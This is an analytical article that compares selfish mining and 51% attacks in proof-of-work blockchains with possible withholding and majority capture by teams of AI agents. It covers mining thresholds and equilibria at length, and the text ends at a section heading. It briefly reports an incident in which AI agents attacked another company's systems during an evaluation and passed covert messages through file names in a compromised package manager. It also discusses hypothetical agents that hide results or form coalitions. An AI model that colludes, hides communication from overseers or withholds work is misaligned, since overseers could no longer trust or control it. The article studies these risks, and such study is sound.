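# Selfish mining and the 51% attack as precedents for withholding and majority capture among AI agents

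## What is being compared, and why?

Selfish mining and the 51% attack are two ways to gain from a proof-of-work blockchain by breaking its rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Proof of work requires anyone adding to the ledger to first solve a puzzle that takes computation. People who do this for payment are called miners. A selfish miner keeps a finished piece of the ledger secret for a while, so that rivals waste effort on work the network will later discard. In a 51% attack, or majority attack, someone with more than half of the computing power rewrites recent entries or shuts other miners out.

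Selfish mining and the 51% attack have rough counterparts among AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and often exchanging messages with other agents. An agent can withhold a finished result, and a group of agents can outvote the rest. Whether the similarity extends further depends on details of both systems, starting with how miners are paid.

### How a proof-of-work chain works

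Anyone can copy a digital file, so the owner of a digital coin could spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts. Satoshi Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) proposed a system without a bank, in which users announce every transaction publicly and the participants agree on a single order in which the transactions happened.

That history comes in blocks. Each block holds a batch of transactions, the identifier of the block before it, an address for the miner's payment and a solution to the puzzle. To find a solution, the miner puts a number into the block and runs the whole block through a hash function, which turns any data into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. If the result is not below a set value, the miner changes the number and tries again, since no faster method is known. Each additional zero required at the front of the string doubles the average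 number of tries, but checking a solution takes only one hash. Because each block contains the identifier of the one before it, anyone who altered an old block would have to redo the work for that block and every block after it.

A miner's chance of finding the next block therefore equals its share of all the computation spent on the puzzle. This share is its mining power, written α. A miner with α = 0.2 finds one block in five on average. Nakamoto called this "one-CPU-one-vote" and contrasted it with one vote per internet address, which anyone able to acquire many addresses could swing. Security researchers call invented participants Sybil identities, and creating them doesn't help a miner find more blocks.

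Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, and the chain forks into two branches. Miners who follow the rules build on the longest branch they know of, or on the one that reached them first if two are equally long. The next block breaks the tie, and everyone moves to the longer branch. ("Longest" is shorthand for the branch with the most work, since the work behind a block can vary, as Harding points out in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details*.) The block on the losing branch becomes an orphan and earns its miner nothing. Accidental forks are rare because a block crosses the network in seconds, while the network finds one only about every ten minutes. *Majority Is Not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2014), which introduced selfish mining, puts the rate at about one fork in every 60 blocks.

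A block that stays in the chain pays its miner new coins plus the fees attached to its transactions. The software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to keep blocks arriving at a steady pace. If the network's total computing power doubles, blocks arrive every five minutes until the difficulty doubles and the old pace returns. A miner who bought no new machines now has half its former share of the computing power and earns half as much. Income thus depends on a miner's share of the blocks that survive, which the miner can raise by finding more blocks or by causing other miners to lose theirs.

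Luck makes this income very uneven. At one block every ten minutes, the network finds about 52,600 blocks a year, so a miner with one hundred-thousandth of the power would wait nearly two years on average to find one. Most miners join a mining pool, whose members work on the same blocks and divide the rewards according to the work each has put in. Joining makes a miner's income steadier without changing its average. A pool with a central coordinator behaves like one large miner, and the mining models usually treat it as one.

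### The belief in proportional pay

Nakamoto's security argument was about rewriting the ledger. As long as honest miners control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers, the honest chain grows faster, and an attacker's chance of catching up shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks they are behind. Nakamoto also argued, more loosely, that an attacker who did overpower the network ought to find it more profitable to collect new coins by the rules than to undermine a currency in which they hold their own wealth.

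This grew into a broader belief that, provided the majority is honest, a miner with a given share of the power earns that share of the rewards and cannot do better by cheating. Eyal and Sirer collected several versions of it. The computer scientist Ed Felten recalled a "folk theorem" that if everyone followed their incentives, everyone would end up following the rules. Another commentator stated the underlying assumption that a coalition with X% of the power can make no more than X% of the revenue. Kroll, Davey and Felten made a formal case for the belief, arguing that honest mining is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by changing strategy alone, but their analysis left out the possibility of withholding blocks.

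The belief mattered because the way rewards are divided affects how large pools grow. If pay is proportional, a miner earns the same in a small pool as in a large one, running costs aside, and miners pool only to get a steady income. If a large pool can earn more than its share, miners have a reason to join it, and the pool can grow towards a majority. Eyal and Sirer showed that a minority which withholds blocks can earn more than its share while everyone else is honest. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that universal honest mining produces a single chain that meets its definition of fair consensus, but that a sufficiently large miner still profits by departing from honest mining. The old belief failed to distinguish reliably rewriting the ledger, which takes a majority, from taking more than one's share of the rewards, which a minority can do.

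### AI agents working in groups

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems by their interactions. A multi-agent system has at least two participants that can be addressed separately, and the output of one can influence the others through messages, shared files or memory, joint decisions, or delegated tasks. The number of underlying models does not matter. Five agents that run on the same language model can form a multi-agent system, but one agent that samples five answers from its model and picks the best is not one.

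A company might set four agents to fix bugs in its accounting software and a fifth to review their work. Each of the four picks a bug from a shared list, works on its own copy of the code and submits a change, perhaps with a message telling the others what it edited. All of them use the same code repository, test server and computing budget. The reviewer reads each change and accepts or rejects it. The reviewer is the aggregator, the rule or lead agent that turns several agents' answers into one decision. The company could instead let the agents vote on each change. Yang and colleagues list common methods of aggregation, including debate, voting, a judge model, consensus and coordination through an orchestrator, an agent that directs the others.

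Such teams are already ordinary products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents two arrangements for its coding agents. Subagents report back to a main agent, while the members of an agent team share a task list and message one another directly. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work in a shared codebase to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Working without active human intervention, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system kernel for three processor families. This took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

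A larger experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has all the parts that matter for the comparison. The researchers gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. Agents working separately on code assigned in advance found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. Cooperation was useful partly because it found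 different flaws, with only 12 appearing in both sets.

In a setup like this, an agent would be withholding if it found a flaw and did not post it. Majority capture, meaning control of a joint decision by a group large enough to determine the aggregator's result, is harder to identify. The arbiter makes the final decision, so even if all 45 agents agreed, they might persuade it but could not outvote it.

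### The proposed correspondences

The table lists each similarity between mining and AI agents as a hypothesis, with a condition that would have to hold for an analysis of mining to apply to agents.

| Proof-of-work mining | AI agents | Condition for the likeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A block found and kept secret | A finished output that an agent does not release | Holding it back costs others something and later gains the holder something |
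| Mining power (α) | The number of agents one party runs, or its share of the computation | A larger share brings proportionally more weight in the result |
| Mining pool | A coalition of agents | The members have gains to share and a way of sharing them |
| Longest-chain rule | The aggregator | The outcome depends on how much support an answer has |
| Orphan block | Work that the aggregator discards | The agent loses something when its work goes to waste |
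| Block reward and fees | A training score, credit for a task, or access to resources | The agent acts so as to get more of it |

The withheld output could correspond to either of two kinds of withholding in mining, which have similar names. In selfish mining, a miner hides blocks from its competitors and publishes them later. In block withholding, a member of a pool never hands over the full solutions it finds, which lowers the pool's income. If one of the four coding agents fixes a bug and never submits the fix, it harms its own team, as the pool member does. It would resemble a selfish miner only if rivals were working on the same bug, it released its fix just in time to make theirs useless, and its reward depended on its share of the accepted fixes. Some deployments might meet these conditions, but an ordinary coding team does not.

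Mining power is also an awkward match for the number of agents. Computation costs money, which keeps a miner from voting many times over. But as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) observe in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, a developer can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost. Counting agents may therefore be more like counting internet addresses, which Nakamoto rejected as a basis for voting, than like measuring computing power. Mining pools also differ from coalitions of agents because pool members join deliberately, while agents that share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence can end up on the same side without any agreement.

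### Why look to other fields at all?

Research on groups of advanced AI agents is young, but other disciplines have studied groups of self-interested actors for much longer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends drawing on those disciplines and gives the regulation of financial markets as an example. The report also provides the most widely used terms for what can go wrong, sorting failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

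Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict arises when agents have different but partly overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else, as when fishers empty a lake they all depend on. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together.

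Mining fits this scheme imperfectly. A pool that mines selfishly is colluding against the other miners, and so is a coalition that assembles a majority. A lone selfish miner is harder to classify. If miners care only about their share of the rewards, one miner's gain is another's loss, and Hammond and colleagues exclude such wholly opposed interests from their definition of conflict. If miners also care about the coins' value, wasted work and lost confidence can leave all of them poorer, so the case counts as conflict.

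Events in 2026 made the vocabulary less hypothetical. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson applies it to a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents had used file names in a compromised internal package manager to exchange messages. Anderson classes this as collusion in a setting meant to keep them independent.

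Several authors have already borrowed from other fields. Idowu and colleagues go through the tools that competition authorities use against cartels, such as fines, audits and leniency for the first member to confess, and propose a version of each for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes its model from the economics of delegation, where a supervisor depends on subordinates who know things the supervisor cannot observe and may hold them back. Mining offers a simple model that yields definite numbers, including the share of mining power above which withholding becomes profitable, and live systems on which to check those numbers. The other fields mostly lack this combination.

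No published work appears to have formally applied the selfish-mining model to AI agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), instead describes research that uses machine learning to find more profitable selfish-mining strategies or to detect an attack in progress. *SquirRL* (2019), a system that searches for such strategies, includes results on "multi-agent selfish mining", but its agents represent strategic miners competing on one chain. Work that applies blockchain ideas to AI agents has so far consisted mainly of defences. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes BlockAgents, a framework in which some language-model agents propose answers and others, the evaluators or "miners", debate a proposal and accept it by majority vote before it is recorded on a blockchain. BlockAgents borrows a voting procedure, a tamper-resistant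 record and a scheme of rewards from blockchains.

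## How can a minority of miners profit by withholding blocks?

A miner who finds a block normally publishes it at once, because an unpublished block earns nothing and a rival may fill the same place in the chain first. The selfish pool that Eyal and Sirer describe takes this risk to waste other miners' work. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on their paper, points out that Nakamoto's design implicitly assumes all miners have the same view of the blockchain.

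In the model, a pool with a share α of the mining power withholds blocks according to a fixed rule. All other miners are honest, meaning they follow the rules and publish every block immediately. The model assumes that blocks cross the network instantly, so only the pool causes forks. The model measures each side's income as its share of the blocks that end up in the chain.

### The strategy, state by state

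The pool's next move depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret branch is longer than the public one.

When the pool has no lead, all miners are working on top of the same block. If an honest miner finds the next block, that miner publishes it and collects the reward. Everyone, including the pool, then builds on the new block, and no finished block is wasted. If the pool finds the next block, it keeps the block secret and starts on a second.

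The pool now has a lead of one, which is the only risky position in the strategy. With probability α, it finds the next block and extends its lead to two. With probability 1−α, an honest miner finds the next block, and the pool immediately publishes its own, leaving the network with two rival blocks at the same height.

The next block settles this tie. If the pool finds it by building on its own block, the pool publishes it and earns two rewards, and the honest miner's block becomes an orphan. Some honest miners may also be building on the pool's block because they received it first. If one of them finds the next block, that miner and the pool earn one reward each, and the competing honest block is still orphaned. But if someone building on the honest block finds the next one, honest miners earn both rewards and the pool's block becomes the orphan.

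The tie-breaking share, γ, is the fraction of honest power that builds on the pool's block. The three outcomes therefore have probabilities α, γ(1−α) and (1−γ)(1−α), and the pool loses its block only in the last. If γ is zero, the first block the pool hides becomes an orphan with probability (1−α)², which is 49% for a pool with 30% of the power and 36% for one with 40%.

Once the pool is two blocks ahead, it no longer risks losing its withheld blocks. When honest miners find a block and cut the lead to one, the pool publishes its entire branch, which is still one block longer than the public one. Every honest miner then switches to the pool's branch. The pool earns the reward for all its blocks, and the honest miner who found the latest public block gets nothing.

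When the pool leads by three or more blocks, it keeps extending its branch and releases one block for each block that honest miners find. Those honest blocks cannot stay in the chain, although their finders don't know it, and the pool is certain of its reward for each block it releases. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, point out that the gradual release is unnecessary. The pool could stay silent until its lead fell to two and then publish everything when honest miners found their next block. Its lead eventually falls to two because the pool has less than half of the mining power.

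### The pool's share of the chain

Each new block raises the lead with probability α or lowers it with probability 1−α, so it is possible to calculate how often the pool is in each position. A pool with 30% of the power has no secret blocks 58% of the time, a lead of one 17% of the time and a lead of two 7% of the time. It is in a tie 12% of the time and further ahead for the remaining 6%. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards that each side earns in each position gives the pool's share of the chain, R:

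R = [α(1−α)²(4α + γ(1−2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2−α)α)]

Eyal and Sirer checked the formula against a simulation of 1,000 equally powerful miners, and the results matched. Withholding pays when R is larger than α, the share that honest mining would bring. Solving for α gives the threshold:

α > (1−γ) / (3−2γ)

If no honest miners build on the pool's block in a tie (γ = 0), the pool needs more than 1/3 of the mining power to profit from withholding. If half of them do (γ = 1/2), it needs more than 1/4. If all of them do (γ = 1), a pool of any size profits because it never loses a tie. The table shows three cases.

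| Pool's power (α) | Tie-breaking share (γ) | Pool's own blocks lost | Honest miners' blocks lost | Pool's share of the chain (R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0 | 28% | 18% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 1/2 | 14% | 24% | 32.7% |
| 40% | 0 | 15% | 39% | 48.4% |

In the first case the pool is below the threshold, so withholding wastes a larger share of its blocks than of the other miners' blocks. Raising γ to 1/2 shifts enough of the waste onto honest miners to turn the pool's loss into a gain, though the total stays at about 212 of every 1,000 blocks found. In the third case the pool gains without any help in ties, because with 40% of the mining power it often gets two blocks ahead.

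The value of γ depends on how fast blocks travel, because Bitcoin miners build on whichever of two tied blocks reached them first. The pool is at a disadvantage because it publishes only after hearing of a rival block. Eyal and Sirer describe how it could overcome this by connecting many virtual miners with no mining power, or Sybil identities, to the network. These would notice honest blocks early, refuse to pass them on and spread the pool's block instead, helping it win ties. For this reason, the first version of *Majority Is Not Enough* put γ close to 1 in Bitcoin and the threshold close to zero. The 2018 version claims only that the protocol has no measures to guarantee a low γ.

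Grunspan and Pérez-Marco object that γ cannot be a constant, since it depends on when each honest block appears. Their objection makes the exact threshold uncertain at any given time, but the threshold is never above 1/3 of the hash power, because a pool larger than that gains even at the worst possible γ.

### Why the profit arrives late

R is a share of the rewards, and a larger share need not mean more money. When the pool has 40% of the power and γ = 0, it finds 400 of every 1,000 blocks, of which 341 survive. Honest miners find the other 600, of which 364 survive. If the puzzle stayed as hard as before, the pool would earn 341 rewards in the time it would have earned 400 by mining honestly. Its costs would be the same, since its machines run at full capacity either way, so withholding would leave it with less money. Honest miners would lose even more, earning 364 rewards instead of 600.

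Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that as long as the difficulty is fixed, no strategy for timing or placing blocks earns more per hour than honest mining. This is because a miner's machines find blocks at a fixed average rate whatever the miner does with them, and an honest miner already collects the rewards for every block it finds, which is the most any miner can collect.

The profit comes from the difficulty adjustment. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks in the chain, aiming for the next 2,016 to take two weeks, and it does not count orphans. In the example, only 705 of every 1,000 blocks found enter the chain, so the first 2,016 take about 20 days. The software then lowers the difficulty by about 30%, as it would if miners had left. The chain returns to one block every ten minutes, and the pool collects 48.4% of the rewards at the normal pace. Grunspan and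 Pérez-Marco therefore call selfish mining an attack on the difficulty adjustment algorithm. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) also attributes the extra revenue to this algorithm.

With the same numbers, the pool needs about 34 days to recover its early loss. During the first 20 days it earns about 975 block rewards, 169 fewer than the roughly 1,144 it would have earned by mining honestly. In each two-week period after that, it earns 975 instead of 806, so it recovers the loss by the end of the first such period. By Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula, a pool with 30% of the power and γ = 1/2 would need about 46 days.

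In their own examples, the shortest possible wait with γ = 1/2 is about 24 days, for a pool with 43% of the power. A pool with 10% would wait ten weeks even if 90% of honest miners built on its block in a tie, and a pool with 1% would wait nearly two years even if 99% did. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, calculated the wait for all combinations of α and γ and found that it is under eight weeks for a wide range of them.

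Researchers disagree about how much the delay matters. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), a literature review, reports that critics doubted selfish mining was feasible or profitable because the attack must last a long time, and it considers their arguments refuted. The refutation holds in the model, where a pool above the threshold always breaks even eventually, but it is less convincing for actual miners, who have bills to pay in the meantime. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) gives an example with electricity costs in which a miner withholds blocks for one difficulty period. Even ignoring the risk of bankruptcy, the miner makes a profit in that period only if electricity is cheap. After the difficulty adjustment, the highest electricity price the miner can afford rises by about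 65%.

Doger and Ulukus find that withholding for one period and then mining honestly during the next, while the puzzle is easy, does little to shorten the wait. The miner is ahead at the end of every second period but falls behind during the following one, so lasting profit takes longer than with continuous selfish mining.

A miner can also gain without withholding blocks, by leaving Bitcoin for a compatible currency until Bitcoin's difficulty falls, then returning for one period to collect easier rewards. The miners who stayed gain just as much per unit of power as the one who left, so manipulating the difficulty need not hurt anyone else on the chain. Selfish mining hurts other miners because it lowers the difficulty by destroying their blocks.

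Block withholding inside a pool can avoid the delay. In the version that Doger and Ulukus study, an attacker mines partly alone and partly as a member of a pool, and withholds the full solutions it finds for the pool. For many combinations of parameters, especially when the pool is small, the attacker profits before any change in difficulty. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that miners are paid only for blocks they find themselves, whereas a pool member also gets a share of the reward for blocks that other members find.

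### Share or amount?

The dispute over the delay is partly about what miners want. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco argue that a business should measure profit per unit of time, and that raising one's share of blocks while lowering one's revenue is generally unsound. They accept the share as a measure only after the difficulty has adjusted, when the two measures are equivalent. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* defends using the share because the number of blocks is arbitrary. A protocol change could double it without making anyone richer, much as a stock split doubles the number of shares in a company. The paper also assumes that miners are long-lived, since most are companies with large fixed investments.

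Doger and Ulukus add that miners compete. Per unit of mining power, honest miners lose more than the selfish miner even in the first period. In the example above, the pool's income falls by 15% and everyone else's by 39%. Mining is an open market, so honest miners whose income no longer covers their costs may switch off their machines or move to another currency, which raises the pool's share of the remaining power.

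Grunspan and Pérez-Marco suggest that the software should count orphans when it sets the difficulty. Withholding would then never earn more per hour than honest mining, provided everyone kept mining. Doger and Ulukus doubt that everyone would, because a miner able to outlast its competitors might accept a loss for as long as theirs was larger. For AI agents, the dispute means that wasting other agents' work is not enough to make withholding profitable. Something must also turn a larger share into a larger income, as the difficulty adjustment does for miners.

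### From a profitable pool to a majority

Eyal and Sirer argued that once a selfish pool crosses the threshold, honest miners who care only about income should join it. With γ = 0, a pool with 40% of the power takes 48.4% of the rewards, so its members earn about 1.21 times their proportional share. Honest miners, with 60% of the power, split the remaining 51.6% and earn about 0.86 times theirs.

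The existing members should also welcome the newcomer, because each of them earns more as the pool grows. At 45% of the mining power, the pool takes 65.2% of the rewards, so each member earns about 1.45 times the proportional share. Eyal and Sirer inferred that members gain because the pool's total revenue grows faster than its size. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco showed that this condition is too weak, because total revenue can grow faster than size while revenue per unit of power falls. The correct condition is that revenue per unit of power rises as the pool grows. They checked that it does, so Eyal and Sirer's conclusion still holds.

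In the first version of *Majority Is Not Enough*, the pool grows until it becomes a majority, and can then ignore every block found by outsiders and keep all the rewards. The 2018 version says only that the pool grows "towards a majority". The formula suggests that income alone would not take the pool past half of the mining power. As the pool approaches half, its share of the chain approaches 100%, and members earn nearly twice their proportional share. Beyond that point there is nothing left to win from outsiders, so each recruit leaves less for the existing members. As other reasons the pool might pass half, the 2018 version mentions members who want to undermine the currency, members who want to take control of it, and momentum in the pool's popularity.

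The argument also requires a pool that is already above the threshold, because below it withholding loses money and gives nobody a reason to join. This condition was plausible in 2013, when, according to Eyal and Sirer, some pools had more than 25% of Bitcoin's mining power, and at times more than 33%.

The attack also requires miners to choose their pool by income alone. Some might refuse to take part out of fairness or to protect the system that pays them. Eyal and Sirer conjecture that such miners are few, and that they certainly hold less than the two-thirds of all mining power that would have to stay honest to rule out a profitable attack.

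Grunspan and Pérez-Marco object that honest miners can be drawn to a selfish pool only if they know what it is doing, in which case the whole network knows, and someone would very likely take countermeasures. The objection is strong but not decisive, because a miner comparing pools needs to see only that one pays better, and a pool can disguise its size by using many addresses. Still, a pool that advertises unusually high payouts gives everyone else a reason to investigate them.

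Growth also makes secrecy harder inside the pool. Members have to build on the hidden blocks, so an infiltrator could learn of and publish them. Eyal and Sirer reply that the manager could show different blocks to different members and expel whoever leaked one. They do not estimate how much this would burden a pool that was admitting strangers quickly.

Finally, the model counts blocks and takes the value of the coin as given. Eyal and Sirer expect that control by one party would deter many users, even if that party wanted to keep the currency useful. If the price started to fall while the pool was still growing, the pool's larger share of the rewards could be worth less than its earlier, smaller share. The model also assumes that every miner outside the pool stays honest, although one who noticed the profits could start withholding too.

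Given these premises, a selfish pool above the threshold has no economic reason to stop growing before it reaches half the mining power, though a real pool might not get that far. Doger and Ulukus describe another route, in which the pool recruits nobody and its share rises because honest miners give up.

### Better strategies than the original

Eyal and Sirer's rule is not the best way to withhold blocks. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) looked for the best strategy against honest miners. Each time someone finds a block, the attacker has up to four options. It can give up its branch and adopt the public one, override the public branch by publishing a longer one, match it by publishing a branch of equal length, or wait.

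Standard methods for such problems maximise a sum of rewards, but the attacker wants to maximise a share, which is a ratio. The researchers therefore guessed a share, ρ, and scored each strategy by adding 1−ρ for each of the attacker's blocks that entered the chain and subtracting ρ for each honest block that did. If the best strategy's average score is positive, the attacker can get more than ρ. If it is negative, ρ was too high. Repeating the calculation with better guesses converges on the largest share the attacker can get and a strategy that achieves it.

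The resulting strategies differ from the original in two ways. First, Eyal and Sirer's pool gives up as soon as the public branch is longer than its own, whereas an optimal attacker often tries to catch up. With about a third of the mining power and γ = 0, an attacker with one secret block keeps going when the public branch has two blocks and gives up only at three. With four secret blocks, it keeps going at six and gives up at seven. Second, optimal attackers match the public branch more often, even when they are well ahead. If some honest miners then build on the attacker's branch, it replaces the honest one with one block fewer than an override requires.

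The optimal strategy earns only slightly more than the original one. With γ = 0, a miner with exactly 1/3 of the power breaks even under the original strategy and earns 33.7% of the rewards under the optimal one. At 47.5% of the power, the original strategy earns 78.3% and the optimal one earns 80.2%. No strategy can earn more than α/(1−α), because each of the attacker's blocks can displace at most one honest block. The original strategy already reaches this limit when γ = 1.

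The threshold also moves only a little. With γ = 0 it drops slightly below 1/3, and at higher values of γ it is the same as for the original strategy. The difference is clearer if miners choose at random between tied branches. Eyal and Sirer proposed this change and expected it to protect against any pool with less than 25% of the power, but Sapirshtein and colleagues found that an optimal attacker would need only 23.2%. Under random choice, half of the honest miners switch to the attacker's branch even if it catches up late, whereas under Bitcoin's existing rule they would stay with the block they saw first. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (2025) lists 0.232 as the threshold for Bitcoin without qualification, but the figure applies only with random tie-breaking.

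Recent work has made these thresholds more certain. Sapirshtein and colleagues used a numerical solver, and an earlier proof by Kiayias and colleagues placed the threshold only between 0.308 and 0.455, in a simplified model where honest miners never build on the attacker's block in a tie. *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo, 2026) allows a wider range of actions and uses two tie-breaking shares, one for when the attacker has caught up with the honest chain and one for when the honest chain has caught up with the attacker. For every combination of the two shares, it proves bounds on the threshold that are less than 0.001 apart. It also proves that the threshold never rises when either share increases.

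All these results assume that blocks spread instantly. When Sapirshtein and colleagues allowed for delays, the threshold fell to zero, so a miner of any size could gain by occasionally breaking the rules. Delays cause accidental forks, and occasionally a fork grows so long that an honest miner is one block behind with many of its own blocks on the shorter branch. Switching to the longer branch would forfeit all of them, so the miner does better to stay and try to find the next two blocks. Such situations are extremely rare for a small miner, and the paper does not calculate how much they would be worth. Göbel and colleagues, who modelled delays differently, found that Eyal and Sirer's original strategy was not profitable. The zero threshold is therefore weak evidence that a small miner would find withholding worth the trouble.

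Besides collecting block rewards, a pool that withholds blocks can also earn money by double spending. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that an attacker can pay a merchant publicly while placing a conflicting payment in its secret branch. If that branch wins after the merchant has handed over the goods, the attacker keeps both the goods and the coins. These attempts cost nothing extra for a pool that already profits from withholding. A pool somewhat below the threshold might make up a small loss on block rewards this way.

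## Does withholding still pay when several miners are strategic?

The thresholds of one third and one quarter apply to a single pool that withholds blocks while everyone else mines honestly. If other miners also withhold, the pool's hidden blocks can lose to theirs as well as to public ones. But other withholders can also help the pool, because they too waste honest miners' work.

### Two withholders can profit where one cannot

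*Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* (Marmolejo-Cossío, Brigham et al., 2019) studies a simplified strategy in which a miner never hides more than two blocks, which leaves few enough situations to solve the model exactly. If miners with no block at stake choose at random between tied branches, a lone strategic miner needs 26.8% of the mining power to profit, slightly more than the 25% needed with the original selfish mining strategy.

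Suppose two miners each have 24% of the mining power. If only one withholds, its share of the rewards falls to 23.1%, but if both do, each gets 25.9%. This is partly because the second miner's blocks stay hidden too, so they do not force the first to publish a lone secret block and risk a tie.

When two miners each have roughly 20% to 27% of the mining power, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to mine honestly and also for both to withhold. Two honest miners would have to switch to withholding together, or one would have to start at a loss and count on the other to follow. In one example, a miner with 20% of the power commits to withholding. A rival with 22.5% then earns more by withholding too, and the first miner ends up with 20.2% of the rewards. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival withholds, the first miner would earn 20.4% by returning to honest mining.

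When miners are unequal, withholding can limit the smaller one's losses. A miner with 34.5% of the mining power gains by withholding, regardless of what a rival with 23.5% does. The smaller miner then earns 22.4% of the rewards if it stays honest and 23.2% if it withholds, so it withholds and still earns less than its proportional share. A large rival can also make withholding unprofitable. A miner with 33% would earn 35.5% by withholding alone, but only 29.4% if a miner with 48% also withheld. Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues describe this as a penalty that the larger miner can impose. The penalty is a weak deterrent in this example because the larger miner earns more by withholding even if the smaller one stays honest.

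*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues, 2026) simulates the original strategy with up to seven equally powerful withholders who do not cooperate. It sets γ, the tie-breaking share, to 1/2 and looks for the smallest power at which each withholder earns its proportional share.

| Number of withholders | Power each one needs | Their combined power |
| --- | --- | --- |
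| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 42% |
| 3 | 19% | 57% |
| 5 | 14% | 70% |
| 7 | 11% | 77% |

As more miners withhold, the share of power each one needs to profit falls, but their combined share rises, and with three or more withholders it is a majority. The low thresholds therefore describe a network in which miners with most of the power have already stopped following the rules. They do not mean that a few small miners could profit at the expense of a large honest network.

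The simulations also fix each miner's strategy and compare the miner's income with its proportional share. They do not test whether a withholder would earn more by mining honestly again or withholding differently.

### When rivals can see the hidden blocks

*Insightful Mining Equilibria* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strategy in which a pool places a spy with negligible mining power in each rival pool to detect selfish mining. If a spy receives a task that builds on an unpublished block, the rival is hiding blocks, and the number of such tasks shows how many.

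The informed pool, which Zhang and colleagues call insightful, uses this knowledge to decide when to withhold. If the rival is ahead, the pool mines honestly and never builds on the rival's block in a tie, which ends the rival's lead as soon as possible. If the pool finds the first block, it withholds much as a selfish miner would. They proved that an insightful pool earns more than an ordinary selfish pool of the same size.

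They then let every pool spy on every other and choose between this strategy and honest mining. Since honest pools can now recognise a withheld block, they always build on the competing block in a tie, so γ is zero. Honest mining by all pools is an equilibrium exactly when the largest pool has no more than 1/3 of the power. Above that, the largest pool withholds, and the second-largest withholds too if it is big enough. By their formula, the second pool needs about 31.9% of the power if the largest has 40%, and about 29.7% if the largest has 45%. A third pool never withholds, because it would need more power than the first two leave.

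Here too, one pool's withholding makes withholding more attractive to another, but the effect is much smaller than in the simulations, and small pools stay honest. This is largely because when one pool hides a block, the others see it and work against it, so two pools do not build up secret leads unnoticed. This protection depends on pools admitting strangers, since a spy cannot join a company that mines only with its own machines.

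### What a learning program does

The calculations so far limit miners to strategies that researchers wrote down in advance. *SquirRL* instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The program learned for itself when to use each of the four moves in Sapirshtein and colleagues' model.

When trained against honest miners with γ = 1/2, the program mined honestly if it had less than 25% of the mining power and withheld blocks if it had more. Its share of the rewards came within 1% of the known optimum. The researchers had given it the option of hiding a block, but it learned when doing so was profitable, even though it was not rewarded for withholding itself.

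The researchers next trained the program against a miner that used Sapirshtein and colleagues' optimal strategy. The program earned more than a second copy of that strategy did in its place. The strategy is therefore not an equilibrium when several miners withhold, and is optimal only if everyone else is honest.

In these contests the program gained 1−α for each of its own blocks in the chain and lost α for every other block, so its total was positive only if it got more than its proportional share. When three equally powerful learners competed, none got more than that share. The researchers added a temporary bonus for waiting to encourage withholding, but the learners still settled on honest mining. In one run where each had 17.3% of the power, a learner began matching rival branches more often, lost reward, and soon stopped.

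That run is consistent with the simulations by Perešíni and colleagues, where three withholders need 19% each. The general finding that three learners do not profit is harder to reconcile with those simulations. A group of withholders may all be able to earn more than their proportional shares while one of them could earn still more by changing strategy, which would break up the arrangement. Or learners who adjust separately may miss an arrangement that pays only if several adopt it at once. *SquirRL* describes its result only as suggestive, and the result applies only to miners with equal power. If one miner has 40% of the power and two others have almost none, the large miner is practically a single withholder, and withholding pays.

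### The miner's dilemma

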